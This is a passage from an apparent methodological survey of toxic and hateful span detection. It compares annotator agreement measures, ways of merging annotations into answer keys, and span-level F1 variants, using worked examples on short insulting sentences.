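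Some researchers report two measures to separate disagreement about boundaries from disagreement about content. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) pairs a version of alpha computed over the full sequence of characters with an F1 score calculated after matching the annotators' spans one to one. *MisSpans* (2026), a dataset of false passages in news stories, reports both exact matches and "relaxed" ones, in which two spans only have to overlap. Relaxed agreement was much higher, so its annotators often found the same problem but marked different boundaries.

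The table applies several measures to the marks of raters A and B.

| Measure | What it compares | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| MASI similarity | the two sets of marked words | 0.33 |
| Kappa over words | 7 words | 0.46 |
| Kappa over characters | 33 characters | 0.49 |
| F1, exact spans | spans with the same start and end | 0.50 |
| F1, overlapping spans | spans that share any character | 1.00 |

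Only the two kappas are corrected for chance. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the paper also names the measure and the unit.

### How much annotators agree

Pavlopoulos and colleagues first measured agreement on 35 posts and found a kappa of 0.61. On larger samples of up to 1,000 posts, kappa was always above 0.55, which they considered reasonably high for such a subjective task. Atil and colleagues found an alpha of 0.55 for spans, almost the same as their 0.56 for whether a text was toxic. They compare their span result with an earlier kappa of 0.55 for toxic spans, but the match is a coincidence because one is calculated from characters and the other by comparing sets.

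Two further studies report figures for both whole-text labels and marked words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agreement for HateXplain and for HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2025), crowdworkers and experts decided whether Reddit comments targeted someone and marked the words that referred to the target.

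| Dataset | Annotators | Measure | Whole text | Words or spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | up to 7 crowdworkers a post | kappa over characters | – | 0.61 (35 posts), above 0.55 (larger samples) |
| TRuST | 6 students, 3 for spans | alpha, with MASI for spans | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| HateXplain | 3 crowdworkers a post | alpha | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain | 2 experts | alpha | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Reddit targets | 5 crowdworkers | kappa | 0.36 | 0.47 |
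| Reddit targets | 3 experts | kappa | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GUS | 5 trained annotators, 10% sample | alpha over tokens | – | 0.78 |

Marking words looks about as hard as labelling whole texts, and sometimes easier, partly because the word-level figures often leave out the hardest cases. The Reddit figures for target words cover only comments that both raters had judged to be targeting someone, and SemEval's raters received only posts that others had judged toxic.

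### When a language model marks first

The GUS figure is clearly the highest in the table, and Powers and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.82 for spans that match exactly. Clear rules may partly explain this agreement, since their annotators had a written codebook, practice sentences and weekly meetings. The text may also have been easier to annotate. A language model wrote most of the sentences, and many just name a group and make a claim about it, whereas comments from real users contain sarcasm, typing errors and references to earlier posts. The measure matters too, because alpha over tokens gives credit for partial overlap that MASI discounts.

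The annotators may also have agreed because they started from the same suggestions. GPT-4o proposed spans for every sentence, and the annotators corrected them. If two annotators both accept a proposed span, they match exactly, even if neither would have marked it unprompted. The high exact-match score is consistent with this explanation, given how hard exact agreement was for the annotators of *MisSpans*, but strict boundary rules would also raise the score.

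Experiments on other annotation tasks suggest that the effect can be large. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowdworkers to assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, with five people labelling each excerpt. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The suggestions did not make them faster, but they made them more confident and strongly changed the labels they chose. Labels chosen by at least three of the five annotators also matched the model's labels more closely when the annotators had seen its suggestions. Experts were also influenced in *The LLM Effect* (2024), where the overlap between their topic labels and a language model's rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see the model's suggestions.

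Two studies provide evidence on the other side. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) is the closest match to GUS, because its experts marked spans. Agreement between an expert who saw suggestions and one who didn't was as high as agreement between two experts who saw none. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators did not accept more suggestions over time, and they corrected many wrong ones. Both studies predate the current generation of language models, whose suggestions are probably more persuasive.

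Shared suggestions probably account for some of the GUS figure, but how much is unknown. Powers and colleagues do not report how many of GPT-4o's spans the annotators changed, and they had no comparison group that worked from unmarked text. Annotating even a few hundred sentences from scratch would help considerably in estimating the effect.

Schroeder and colleagues found that language models scored significantly higher when the answer key came from people who had seen model suggestions. A high score on such a key may partly measure how closely a system resembles the model that made the suggestions.

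### Union, majority and intersection

The simplest way to merge marks is to count how many raters marked each character and keep the characters marked by enough raters to reach a threshold. For raters A, B and C, three common thresholds give three different keys.

| Key | Rule | Marked text | Toxic characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | at least one rater | "idiot", "piece of garbage" | 21 |
| Majority | at least two of the three | "idiot", "garbage" | 12 |
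| Intersection | all three raters | "garbage" | 7 |

A detector that returns "idiot" and "garbage" would have a character F1 of 0.73 against the union, 1.00 against the majority key and 0.74 against the intersection.

The union of the raters' marks keeps words that only one rater noticed, such as a coded insult, but it also keeps every accidental mark. The intersection keeps only words that every rater marked, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows, since one careless rater can empty it. Majority voting is the usual compromise, and SemEval's key uses it, counting a character as toxic if most of the post's raters marked it. For posts with only two raters, a majority requires both, so the key is the intersection and the rule is stricter than for other posts.

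Voting on characters can also produce a combination of spans that no rater marked. Suppose one rater marks "complete idiot", another only "idiot" and a third only "complete". Each word gets two votes but the space between them gets one, so a majority vote puts two separate spans in the key. This hardly affects a score that counts characters, but a system that returns "complete idiot" would fail an exact-match test.

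Merging annotations usually makes agreement look higher. In the Reddit study, pairs of crowdworkers agreed on whether a comment targeted someone with a kappa of only 0.36. After Barbarestani and colleagues merged the crowd's answers by majority vote and the experts' answers by discussion and voting, agreement between the two merged sets was 0.58. Voting had removed much of the variation between individuals. Agreement between two merged keys is evidence that the keys are stable, but it is weak evidence of how often two people agree.

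### How voting leaves a key empty

In the sentence "Only a clown would trust that crook's silly plan," one rater marks "clown", another "crook" and a third "silly". All three found something toxic, but each word has only one vote, so a majority-vote key is empty. A key made from the union of their marks contains all three words.

Adding raters does not always prevent an empty key. Out of seven raters, three might mark "clown", three "crook" and one "silly". No word gets the four votes it needs, so the key is empty, just as it would be if nobody had marked anything. A system that marks "clown" then gets no credit, even though three raters marked the same word. Some scoring rules give empty keys a lot of weight.

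SemEval's tick box for wholly toxic comments can also leave the answer key empty. If four of seven raters ticked it instead of highlighting anything, no character could be highlighted by a majority. Pavlopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their way of combining annotations may have contributed to the number of posts without spans.

An adjudicator can deal with such cases by deciding that all three marks belong in the key. GUS used adjudication for this kind of disagreement. It is slower than voting and makes the key depend on one person's judgement, but it avoids treating a split vote as agreement that nothing is toxic.

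### Mistakes in the SemEval key

Competitors who studied their systems' errors found that some of them were errors in the key. Pavlopoulos and colleagues group these into three types:

- toxic words that the key misses
- harmless words that it marks
- repeated words that it marks in one place in a post but not in another

The last type can easily result from voting. If a post uses "idiot" twice, a rater may highlight only the first. If one rater marks both and two mark only the first, the key will omit the second. A system that correctly marks both then loses precision. Builders can find many such cases automatically by searching each text for other occurrences of its marked words, but a person should check them, because the same word can be harmless elsewhere in the post.

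One team also found biased labels for racial and ethnic terms in the key. Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest using more annotators per post to address these problems. More annotators would outvote individual mistakes, but they would not help with a bias most of them share or a vote that splits several ways.

### Keeping the disagreement

Majority voting treats the minority view as a mistake, though sometimes the minority has noticed something the other annotators missed. Muscato and colleagues argue that keeping only the majority view can silence the people best placed to recognise subtle hostility, such as members of the targeted group.

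An alternative is a soft key, which records the share of raters who marked each word, whereas a hard key records only yes or no. In the example, "idiot" gets 2/3, "piece of" gets 1/3 and "garbage" gets 1. These shares are enough to calculate the union, majority and intersection, none of which preserves the shares themselves.

Competitions on finding false passages in the output of language models already score systems this way. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports that each system received two scores. One compared its spans with the characters that more than half of the annotators had marked, and the other measured how well its ranking of the characters matched the annotators' marks. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a later competition in which systems give a probability for every character. The organisers measure the correlation between these probabilities and the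 annotators' marks, and the overlap between the systems' spans and the annotators' spans. The key for the overlap score is a union, which includes every character that any annotator marked.

*Disagreeing Rationales* is the fullest test of these choices on hateful text. Muscato and colleagues trained BERT models, small language models that read a whole text at once, to classify posts in HateXplain and HateBRXplain and identify the words behind each label. They selected those words using the attention weight the model gave each token. They used two existing training methods, Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP) and Supervised Rational Attention (SRA). MRP trains the model to fill in hidden parts of human rationales, then to classify posts. SRA trains it to classify posts while pushing its attention towards the words that people marked.

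Muscato and colleagues trained models on different keys: a majority vote, the union of all marks, a random selection of words, the whole text, or a soft key. The soft versions usually also replaced each post's single label with the spread of annotators' labels. The study's hard scores used majority labels and yes-or-no word choices. Its soft scores measured how close a model came to the annotators' spread of labels and how well it ranked the words the annotators had marked above the rest.

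The table shows some of the results for SRA. Token F1 is a hard score for the words, and ranking is a soft one (the area under the precision-recall curve). Label distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution of labels and the annotators', so lower is better.

| Data | Training key | Label macro F1 | Token F1 | Ranking | Label distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | majority | 0.682 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.180 |
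| HateXplain | union | 0.662 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.124 |
| HateXplain | soft | 0.673 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.120 |
| HateBRXplain | majority | 0.906 | 0.745 | 0.831 | 0.061 |
| HateBRXplain | union | 0.897 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.063 |
| HateBRXplain | soft | 0.909 | 0.655 | 0.814 | 0.048 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer keys generally do better on both kinds of score. Their results support this for the English data, where the soft key improved the choice of words on both measures and barely reduced classification performance. On the Portuguese data, the majority key was better at finding the words. Annotators agreed more there, so there was less disagreement to learn from. It also had only two annotators, so the share of them marking a word could only be 0, 1/2 or 1.

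The training details mattered as much as the key. Another soft version of SRA, with a different loss function (the formula that penalises errors in training), had a token F1 of only 0.474 on the English data and 0.322 on the Portuguese. For MRP, a soft key raised token F1 on the English data from 0.504 to 0.552 but lowered the ranking score from 0.745 to 0.435. Each configuration used one fixed random seed, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance.

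The choice of score can change which system looks best. Across the English configurations, hard and soft label F1 had a correlation of −0.58, so models that did well against majority labels tended to do worse against the full spread of annotators' labels. That correlation is rough because there were only about ten configurations. The hard and soft word scores agreed better, with correlations of 0.50 in English and 0.65 in Portuguese.

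One example in the paper is a HateXplain post that attacks supporters of immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech and one called it offensive. Only the annotator who chose "offensive" marked the word "idiot". The model trained on majority keys returned exactly the six words that at least two annotators had marked. The soft model returned all nine words that anyone had marked, including "idiot", but it gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7 and hate speech 0.3, roughly the reverse of the annotators' votes.

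People also disagree when they judge the results. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate the soft model's highlighted words on 40 posts. For a joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the raters gave the highlights scores from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale of how sensible they were. For a post with an explicit insult, four of the five raters gave the same score.

There is some evidence that soft labels help most with implicit cases. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) compares two models for detecting enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. The models had the same architecture and learned from the same annotations, but one used majority labels and the other used soft labels. Recall on implicit enthymemes was 0.608 with majority labels and 0.706 with soft ones. Annotators disagreed most about these cases, and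 majority voting had often labelled them "none". The training objectives also differed, so soft labels may not account for the whole gain. Implicit hate has the same problem, because a vote discards an allusion that only one annotator recognised.

Soft keys still require careful annotation. A share of 1/3 can mean that one rater understood a reference the others missed, or that one rater clicked on the wrong word. Muscato and colleagues accept that some disagreement is noise from errors, unreliable annotators or the annotation scheme itself. Publishing each rater's marks, as the 2022 release of the SemEval posts does, lets users check for such errors and build whichever key suits their purpose.

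## Matching predicted spans with the answer key: precision, recall and F1

Scoring predicted spans against an answer key requires a definition of a match. In the sentence "That idiot is a piece of garbage.", the answer key marks "idiot" (characters 5 to 9) and "piece of garbage" (16 to 31). The system marks "idiot" and "garbage" (25 to 31), so it finds both insults but starts the second span nine characters late. Under five common definitions of a match, this prediction's F1 score ranges from 0.50 to 0.84.

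### Counting characters or words

Character F1 compares two sets of positions. If K is the set of characters that the key marks and S is the set that the system marks, then

precision = |K ∩ S| / |S|

recall = |K ∩ S| / |K|

Here K ∩ S is the set of characters in both K and S, and the bars give the number of characters in a set. The system marked 12 characters, all of them in the key, so precision is 12/12 = 1. The key has 21 characters, so recall is 12/21 = 0.57, and F1 is 0.73. Pavlopoulos and colleagues scored the SemEval competition this way, computing F1 for each post and then averaging over posts.

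An extra letter or a missing article hardly changes character F1, which helps when reasonable annotators would draw slightly different boundaries. But long spans count for more. "Piece of garbage" makes up 16 of the 21 characters in the answer key, so a system that found only that span would have a recall of 0.76, and one that found only "idiot" would have a recall of 0.24. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) object to this weighting for translation errors in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*. Each span in their data is one error, and they argue that all errors should have equal weight, whatever their length. The same argument applies to insults if the aim is to count them.

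*Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) points out that character F1 also gives a score of 0 to every prediction with no overlap, whether it marks one wrong character or a long stretch of harmless text. When researchers score each post separately, a system that has missed the insult therefore doesn't lower its score by marking more harmless text. If they pool the characters of all posts, the longer mistake lowers precision more.

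Word F1 uses the same formulas with words as the unit. The system marked two of the four words in the key and no others, so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 0.67. Long words no longer count for more than short ones, but long spans still count for more than short spans.

Word F1 and character F1 are little affected by where one span ends and the next begins. If the key marks "stupid" and "idiot" as two insults and the system returns "stupid idiot" as one, word F1 is 1, and character F1 is 0.96 because only the space is wrong. Comparing BIO tags exposes the error, since "idiot" is B in the key and I in the prediction. But it can also count a correctly found word as an error when the predicted span starts late, a problem that Amigó, Álvarez-Mellado and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating Sequence Labeling on the basis of Information Theory*. In the earlier example, "garbage"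 is I in the key, because it continues a span, and B in the prediction, because it starts one. Only the tag for "idiot" matches, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/4 and F1 is 0.33. One remedy is to tag the spaces as well as the words, which Amigó and colleagues credit to a 2010 paper by Esuli and Sebastiani. The space in "stupid idiot" is then inside the span if the phrase is one insult and outside if it is two, so no B tag is necessary.

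### Matching whole spans

Exact-match F1 counts spans. A predicted span is a hit only if it starts and ends where a key span does:

precision = exact matches / predicted spans

recall = exact matches / key spans

"Idiot" matches and "garbage" does not, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50.

Exact matching counts the late start on the second span as two errors, a miss for the key's "piece of garbage" and a false alarm for the system's "garbage". If the system had marked just "idiot", it would have had only the miss, and its F1 would have been 0.67. Exact matching therefore gives a higher score for skipping the second insult than for finding its most important word. Ortmann (2022), in *Fine-Grained Error Analysis and Fair Evaluation of Labeled Spans*, warns that developers who optimise for this score could end up with systems that skip difficult cases.

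Exact matching works best when spans are very short. Amigó and colleagues recommend it for spans of one or two tokens, the length of most spans in the SemEval data. On longer spans, even people score poorly against each other. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, used 154 texts in which about 11 people per text had marked the passages that a language model had made up. They treated each person's marks as a system's prediction and scored them against the majority of the other annotators. The average F1 was 0.29 with exact matching and 0.65 at the character level. On data like this, a system with an exact-match F1 of 0.3 may be doing as well as a person.

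A more lenient rule accepts a predicted span that overlaps a key span by enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = characters in both spans / characters in either span

The overlap is 5/5 = 1 for "idiot" and 7/16 = 0.44 for "garbage" and "piece of garbage". The second is below the common threshold of 50%, so that span still fails and F1 is again 0.50. Any threshold makes the score jump. One more shared character would bring the overlap to 8/16, and if exactly half counts as a match, F1 would go from 0.50 to 1.00.

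Lowering the threshold to a single shared character would give the original prediction an F1 of 1.00. So would accepting any span with a correct left or right boundary, a rule some biomedical researchers have used. But lenient rules are easy to exploit. Perrella and colleagues had four large language models mark translation errors, then added characters to both ends of every marked span. Scores rose under any-overlap matching, because longer spans are more likely to overlap a span in the key, but fell to nearly zero under exact matching after only a few characters were added.

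The choice of matching rule can also change how systems rank. Perrella and colleagues used four rules to score 13 systems on data from a 2025 translation competition. One system came first with exact matching, seventh with any-overlap matching, sixth with a form of partial credit, and twelfth under the competition's own rule, which counts characters and so gives long spans more weight.

### Partial credit

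Partial credit gives each span a score between 0 and 1. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, used it for passages that contain propaganda techniques, which range from single words to several sentences. Amigó and colleagues trace the idea to a 2013 paper by Johansson and Moschitti on expressions of opinion. If s is a predicted span and t is a key span, the formulas are:

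precision = (1 / number of predicted spans) × sum of |s ∩ t| / |s|

recall = (1 / number of key spans) × sum of |s ∩ t| / |t|

The sums run over every pairing of a predicted span with a key span. Both predicted spans in the example lie entirely inside the key, so precision is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. Recall is the average of 5/5 and 7/16, which is 0.72. F1 is 0.84.

This measure gives every span the same weight regardless of length, so a boundary error lowers the score more in a short span than in a long one. Missing one character of "idiot" lowers that span's recall by a fifth, while missing one character of "piece of garbage" lowers it by a sixteenth. The measure therefore suits data that contains both single-word spans and whole clauses.

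Papers that cite the 2019 formula do not always use it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues cite it for the SemEval score, and Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) cite it for theirs in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, but both papers define plain character F1, which gives the example 0.73 instead of 0.84. Kasner and colleagues do use partial credit. A reader comparing scores therefore has to check the formula in each paper.

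*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), the overview of a competition on the same kind of data, misprints the formulas by swapping the two lengths, so that precision divides by the length of the key span and recall by the length of the predicted one. In the example, this only exchanges precision and recall. But a system that marked the whole sentence as a single span would have a precision of 2, although precision cannot exceed 1. With the 2019 formulas, it has a precision of 21/33 = 0.64 and a recall of 1. The competition's scoring program may well have been correct, but the 2019 version is the safer starting point for anyone writing their own.

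The 2020 overview adds the useful step of merging overlapping spans before scoring. Without it, a system that returned both "piece of garbage" and "garbage" would score 16/16 + 7/16 = 1.44 for one key span.

Merging doesn't help with spans that a system has broken into pieces. If the key has "idiot" and "piece of garbage" and a system marks "idiot", "piece" and "garbage", its precision is 1 and its recall is the average of 1 and 12/16, or 0.88. F1 is 0.93, although the system has reported three insults instead of two. Amigó and colleagues tested this on a Spanish dataset of names by splitting every multi-word name into two adjacent parts. Partial-credit F1 and word F1 stayed at 1.00, while exact-match F1 fell to 0.37.

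Perrella and colleagues fix this by pairing each predicted span with at most one key span, choosing the pairs that give the highest F1. In the three-piece prediction, "garbage" is paired with "piece of garbage", and "piece" is left as a false alarm. Precision falls to 2/3, recall to 0.72 and F1 to 0.69. *MAFALDA* (2023), a benchmark for fallacies in arguments, similarly compares each span only with its best match.

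### Counting a boundary error once

Ortmann's solution to the double penalty keeps exact matching but adds new kinds of error, building on a 2006 blog post by the computational linguist Christopher Manning. A predicted span with the right label that overlaps a key span without matching it is a boundary error. A span with the right boundaries and the wrong label is a labelling error, and one with both faults is a labelling-boundary error. "Miss" and "false alarm" then apply only to spans that overlap nothing. Each error counts once:

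F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors)

The example has one hit and one boundary error, so F1 is 2/3 = 0.67, the same as if the system had skipped the second insult. For precision and recall, Ortmann counts each boundary error as half a false alarm and half a miss, which makes both 0.67. She also suggests a weighted version for uses where an approximate location is good enough. It counts a boundary error as half a hit, which raises the example's score to 0.86.

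Ortmann tried the method on three German tasks. F1 rose from 85.1 to 88.8 for names and by less for the other two tasks. The breakdown of errors is probably more useful than the higher scores. Boundary errors made up 14% of errors on names and 59% on short phrases, so the two systems need different improvements. The traditional counts of misses and false alarms had looked the same for both tasks. Ortmann recommends reporting the new scores alongside the established ones so that results remain comparable with earlier work.

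Annotators often mark the same error at different lengths. In Belikova and Rykov's data, when two annotators both marked something but their annotations differed, one person's spans were nested inside the other's 22% of the time. Belikova and Rykov's Span Coverage F1 therefore counts a predicted span as correct if it lies completely inside a key span. Precision is the share of predicted spans that are correct, and recall is the share of key spans that contain at least one predicted span. The example scores 1.00.

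Belikova and Rykov found that predictions cut down to a single character inside each span still scored 1.00 on Span Coverage F1, although they covered only about 3% of the marked text. The same predictions had a character F1 of 0.06. The researchers therefore present Span Coverage F1 as a supplement to overlap scores. It also gives no credit to a predicted span that extends even one letter beyond the key.

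Amigó and colleagues propose a measure based on how much information each word adds. In its simplest form, the first word of a span counts 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The system's spans, "idiot" and "garbage", are then worth 2 in total, and the key's, "idiot" and "piece of garbage", are worth 2.83. The score is three times the value of the overlap, minus the value of the system's spans, minus the value of the key's, which is 3 × 2 − 2 − 2.83 = 1.17. Rescaling so that an empty answer scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1 gives 0.71. The full version gives rare words more weight than common ones, so missing "garbage" lowers the score more than missing "of". Amigó and colleagues concede that their measure is harder to interpret than ordinary precision and recall.

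The table scores four different predictions for the sentence.

| Measure | "idiot", "garbage" | "idiot" only | "idiot", "piece of" | the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character F1 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Word F1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Exact-match F1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| F1 at 50% IoU | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Partial-credit F1 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Ortmann's F1, unweighted | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
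| Span Coverage F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 |

No measure in the table puts the first prediction alone at the top, though most people would call it the best. Marking "piece of" and leaving out "garbage" does at least as well on every row, because these measures count letters, words or boundaries regardless of which word is the insult. Marking the whole sentence gets the highest character F1 because the sentence is short and mostly toxic. In a post of 205 characters, the SemEval average, marking everything would score only 0.19.

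### Several labels

If spans have labels, a system can put a span in the right place and call it the wrong thing. The 2019 partial-credit formula gives no credit for a pair whose labels differ. This makes the score simple, but it mixes two kinds of failure. *Extensive Error Analysis and a Learning-Based Evaluation of Medical Entity Recognition Systems* (2020) describes how a 2013 competition on drug names separated them by reporting four scores:

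- strict: the boundaries and the label are both right
- exact boundary: the boundaries are right, whatever the label
- partial boundary: the spans overlap, whatever the label
- type: the label is right and the spans overlap

If the key labels both spans in the example as insults, a system that marks "idiot" as a threat passes only the second and third tests for that span. A system that marks "garbage" as an insult passes only the third and fourth tests for that span.

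Kasner and colleagues similarly use two F1 scores. The "hard" score counts an overlap only if the labels match, while the "soft" score ignores the labels. The difference between them shows how much of the error comes from choosing the wrong label.

Per-type F1 is F1 computed separately for each label. It reveals failures on rare labels that an overall score can hide. Suppose a detector tags the GUS sentence "immigrants are job-stealers" and fails only to tag "job-stealers" as unfair. It finds four of the five correct tags and adds no incorrect ones, so its overall F1 is 0.89. Its per-type F1 is 1 for generalizations, 1 for stereotypes and 0 for unfairness.

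Hamming loss is the share of all yes-or-no decisions that are wrong, so lower is better. With the six slots per token that Powers and colleagues use, the formula is:

Hamming loss = wrong slots / (number of tokens × 6)

The three words have 18 slots, and the detector got one wrong, so its Hamming loss is 1/18 = 0.06. Marking nothing would give 5/18 = 0.28. But if the same three words were in a 35-word comment with no other bias, marking nothing would give 5/210 = 0.02, which looks excellent. Because most slots are empty in real text, Hamming loss is a poor measure of whether a detector finds rare labels. In Powers and colleagues' results, two encoder models had similar Hamming losses of 0.05 and 0.07, but their F1 scores for unfairness were 0.61 and 0.05. The paper's Hamming losses for individual labels are identical to the F1 scores for those labels, which is almost certainly a copying error,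 so only the overall figures are usable.

### Scoring tuples

In tuple schemes, the system also has to pair each target with the right argument. Given "The mayor is a crook, but her deputy is honest", a system might pair "The mayor" with "honest" and "her deputy" with "a crook". Its F1 would be 1 for targets and 1 for arguments, because it found all of them, but 0 for pairs.

Lyu and colleagues explain that TBO and STATE ToxiCN both score single fields and combinations of fields. TBO's strictest score requires the target, argument and harmfulness label to match exactly. Another score ignores the label, and a third uses only the target and label. STATE ToxiCN scores targets, arguments, target-argument pairs, triples that include the hateful label, and complete sets of four fields. Each score has a hard version, which requires the exact words in every field, and a soft version, which accepts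 overlapping spans. If a system returns "crook" instead of "a crook" for the mayor and gets everything else right, it gets one of two tuples right under hard matching and can get both right under soft matching. Kasner and colleagues use "hard" and "soft" differently, to describe labels.

The gap between the two versions can be huge. Lyu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 some examples and asked it to extract tuples from the Chinese posts. Its scores, as percentages, were:

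| What has to match | Hard F1 | Soft F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 54.2 | 65.8 |
| Argument | 18.9 | 62.1 |
| Target and argument | 13.8 | 43.9 |
| Target, argument and hateful label | 10.6 | 31.5 |

GPT-5.4 usually found roughly the right argument but rarely chose the same first and last character as the annotators. This gap was much smaller for targets, probably because they are often short names for a person or group. Lyu and colleagues' multi-step method raised GPT-5.4's hard score for arguments to 23.1 but lowered its soft score to 56.6, so whether it is an improvement depends on how much exact boundaries matter to the user.

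### When a model gives every word a score

Many models give each word a score, such as a probability or an attention weight, and the user chooses the threshold a word must reach to count as marked. F1 depends on that threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids choosing one by calculating precision and recall as the threshold is lowered step by step, then measuring the area under the resulting curve.

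Suppose a model ranks the words of the example in this order, from most to least toxic: "idiot", "garbage", "That", "piece", "of", "is", "a". A common way to calculate the area is to average the precision at each key word's position in the ranking. "Idiot" is first (1/1), "garbage" second (2/2), "piece" fourth (3/4) and "of" fifth (4/5), so AUPRC is 0.89. With a threshold between "garbage" and "That", the model would mark two words and have a word F1 of 0.67, while with one just below "of", it would mark five and have an F1 of 0.89.

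A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of words that are in the key. That share is 0.57 for this sentence but less than 0.1 for a typical SemEval post, so AUPRC values from datasets with different amounts of toxic text are not comparable.

A good AUPRC also does not guarantee good spans. The MRP and SRA models that Muscato and colleagues trained on HateXplain's majority keys ranked the words about equally well, with AUPRCs of 0.745 and 0.753. But when the researchers turned the models' word scores into marked words, F1 at 50% IoU was 0.141 for MRP and 0.539 for SRA. The conversion from scores to marks probably explains much of that gap. A system that will show highlights to readers needs a threshold chosen on separate data and an F1 reported at that threshold.

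### From tokens to characters

Most models label tokens, but the SemEval answer key and many others list character positions. Converting between the two can change the score of an otherwise identical prediction.

If a model splits "garbage" into "garb" and "age" and keeps the other words whole, the key in the example has five tokens instead of four, and the system has marked three of them. Token F1 is then 0.75 instead of 0.67. Models split words differently, so their token scores are comparable only if the scorer first combines the pieces into words. The scorer then needs a rule for words whose pieces have different tags, such as marking the word if its first piece is marked or if any piece is. The taggers in the two best SemEval systems avoided the problem by predicting one tag for each whole word.

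The tags for word pieces also need a consistent rule. Powers and colleagues give the B-then-I rule in one place but write elsewhere that every piece inherits the label of its word. If a programmer followed the second description literally, "garb" and "age" would both be tagged B, which splits one word into two spans and fails an exact match.

Models can also produce impossible sequences, such as an I tag with no B before it. Suppose the system tags "idiot" as B, "piece of" as O and "garbage" as I. Powers and colleagues change the stray I to O, which leaves only "idiot" and gives a character F1 of 0.38. Another common repair changes the I to B, which keeps "garbage" and gives a character F1 of 0.73. With exact matching, the first repair scores higher, at 0.67 compared with 0.50. Powers and colleagues also describe adding a conditional random field, a layer that learns which tags can follow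 which. This prevents most of these cases, but their main results do not use it. Papers that use BIO tags should state the repair rule, since it can affect scores more than the differences between models do.

A program that marks the characters of each tagged word but skips the spaces between words splits "piece of garbage" into three spans. If the correct spans in a text are "idiot" and "piece of garbage", even a system with perfect tags would then have a character F1 of only 0.95, and "piece of garbage" would fail an exact match. The correct method is to mark everything from the start of the span's first word to the end of its last word. Some tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, attach each space to the word after it, so the span for "idiot" starts one character early.

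Kasner and colleagues give the end of a span as the position of its last character, while Semin and colleagues give the position after it. If a scorer mixes up the two conventions, a perfect prediction for the example can lose the last letter of each span. Its character F1 is then still 0.95, but its exact-match F1 is 0.

Converting the answer key to tags and back to characters, then scoring the result against the original key, catches most of these faults. Any score below 1.00 means either that the conversion has a fault or that the key has spans that tags can't represent, such as one that starts in the middle of a word. Long texts also need a check, because a model can't mark anything after the point where its input is cut off. Powers and colleagues, for example, cut their inputs to 128 tokens.

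### Choosing a measure

Small boundary errors hardly matter when spans are used for highlighting. A moderator who sees "garbage" highlighted will look at the right part of the comment and read the words around it. Partial-credit F1 is a good main score because it treats short and long insults equally. Results tables should also have a separate column for precision, since a system that highlights whole sentences can get a respectable F1 without reducing how much the moderator has to read. For data with very long spans, such as BAIT's, exact matching would mostly measure agreement on boundaries that readers don't notice.

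Masking and deleting words require more accurate boundaries. Readers can usually guess a partly masked word, so a word should count as found only if the system marked all of it. Recall matters most for masking, although missing "piece of" does little harm because "garbage" is hidden anyway. Missing those words matters more in deletion. Removing "idiot" and "garbage" from the example leaves "That is a piece of.", which still needs repair. For deletion, the best of these measures are exact-match F1 and word-level precision, which shows how much harmless text the system would remove.

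Counting incidents, for instance to compare how many insults appear on two forums, requires a measure that pairs predicted and annotated spans one to one. Character F1 is a poor choice because it hardly changes when a system merges two insults or splits one. Ortmann's F1 and the one-to-one partial credit of Perrella and colleagues both penalise such errors. It also helps to compare the number of spans in each text. As a sanity check, Kasner and colleagues correlate the system's counts with the annotators' counts. This correlation can be high even if the system finds twice as many insults in every post, so the totals need comparing too.

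## Averaging the scores: empty answer keys, the neutral class and simple baselines

After matching predictions with the answer key, a researcher has to combine thousands of results into one score. This means deciding how to score texts with empty answer keys, how to average the results, and which classes to include. For the same predictions, these choices can change F1 by more than the gap between the best and median systems in a competition.

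### Posts with nothing to find

F1 is undefined when the answer key is empty, because recall becomes 0/0. For the SemEval competition, Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave a post an F1 of 1 if both the key and the system's output were empty, and 0 if only one was. A system that marks even one character in a post with an empty key therefore gets 0. *You Only Prompt Once* (2023) uses the same rule to test prompted language models.

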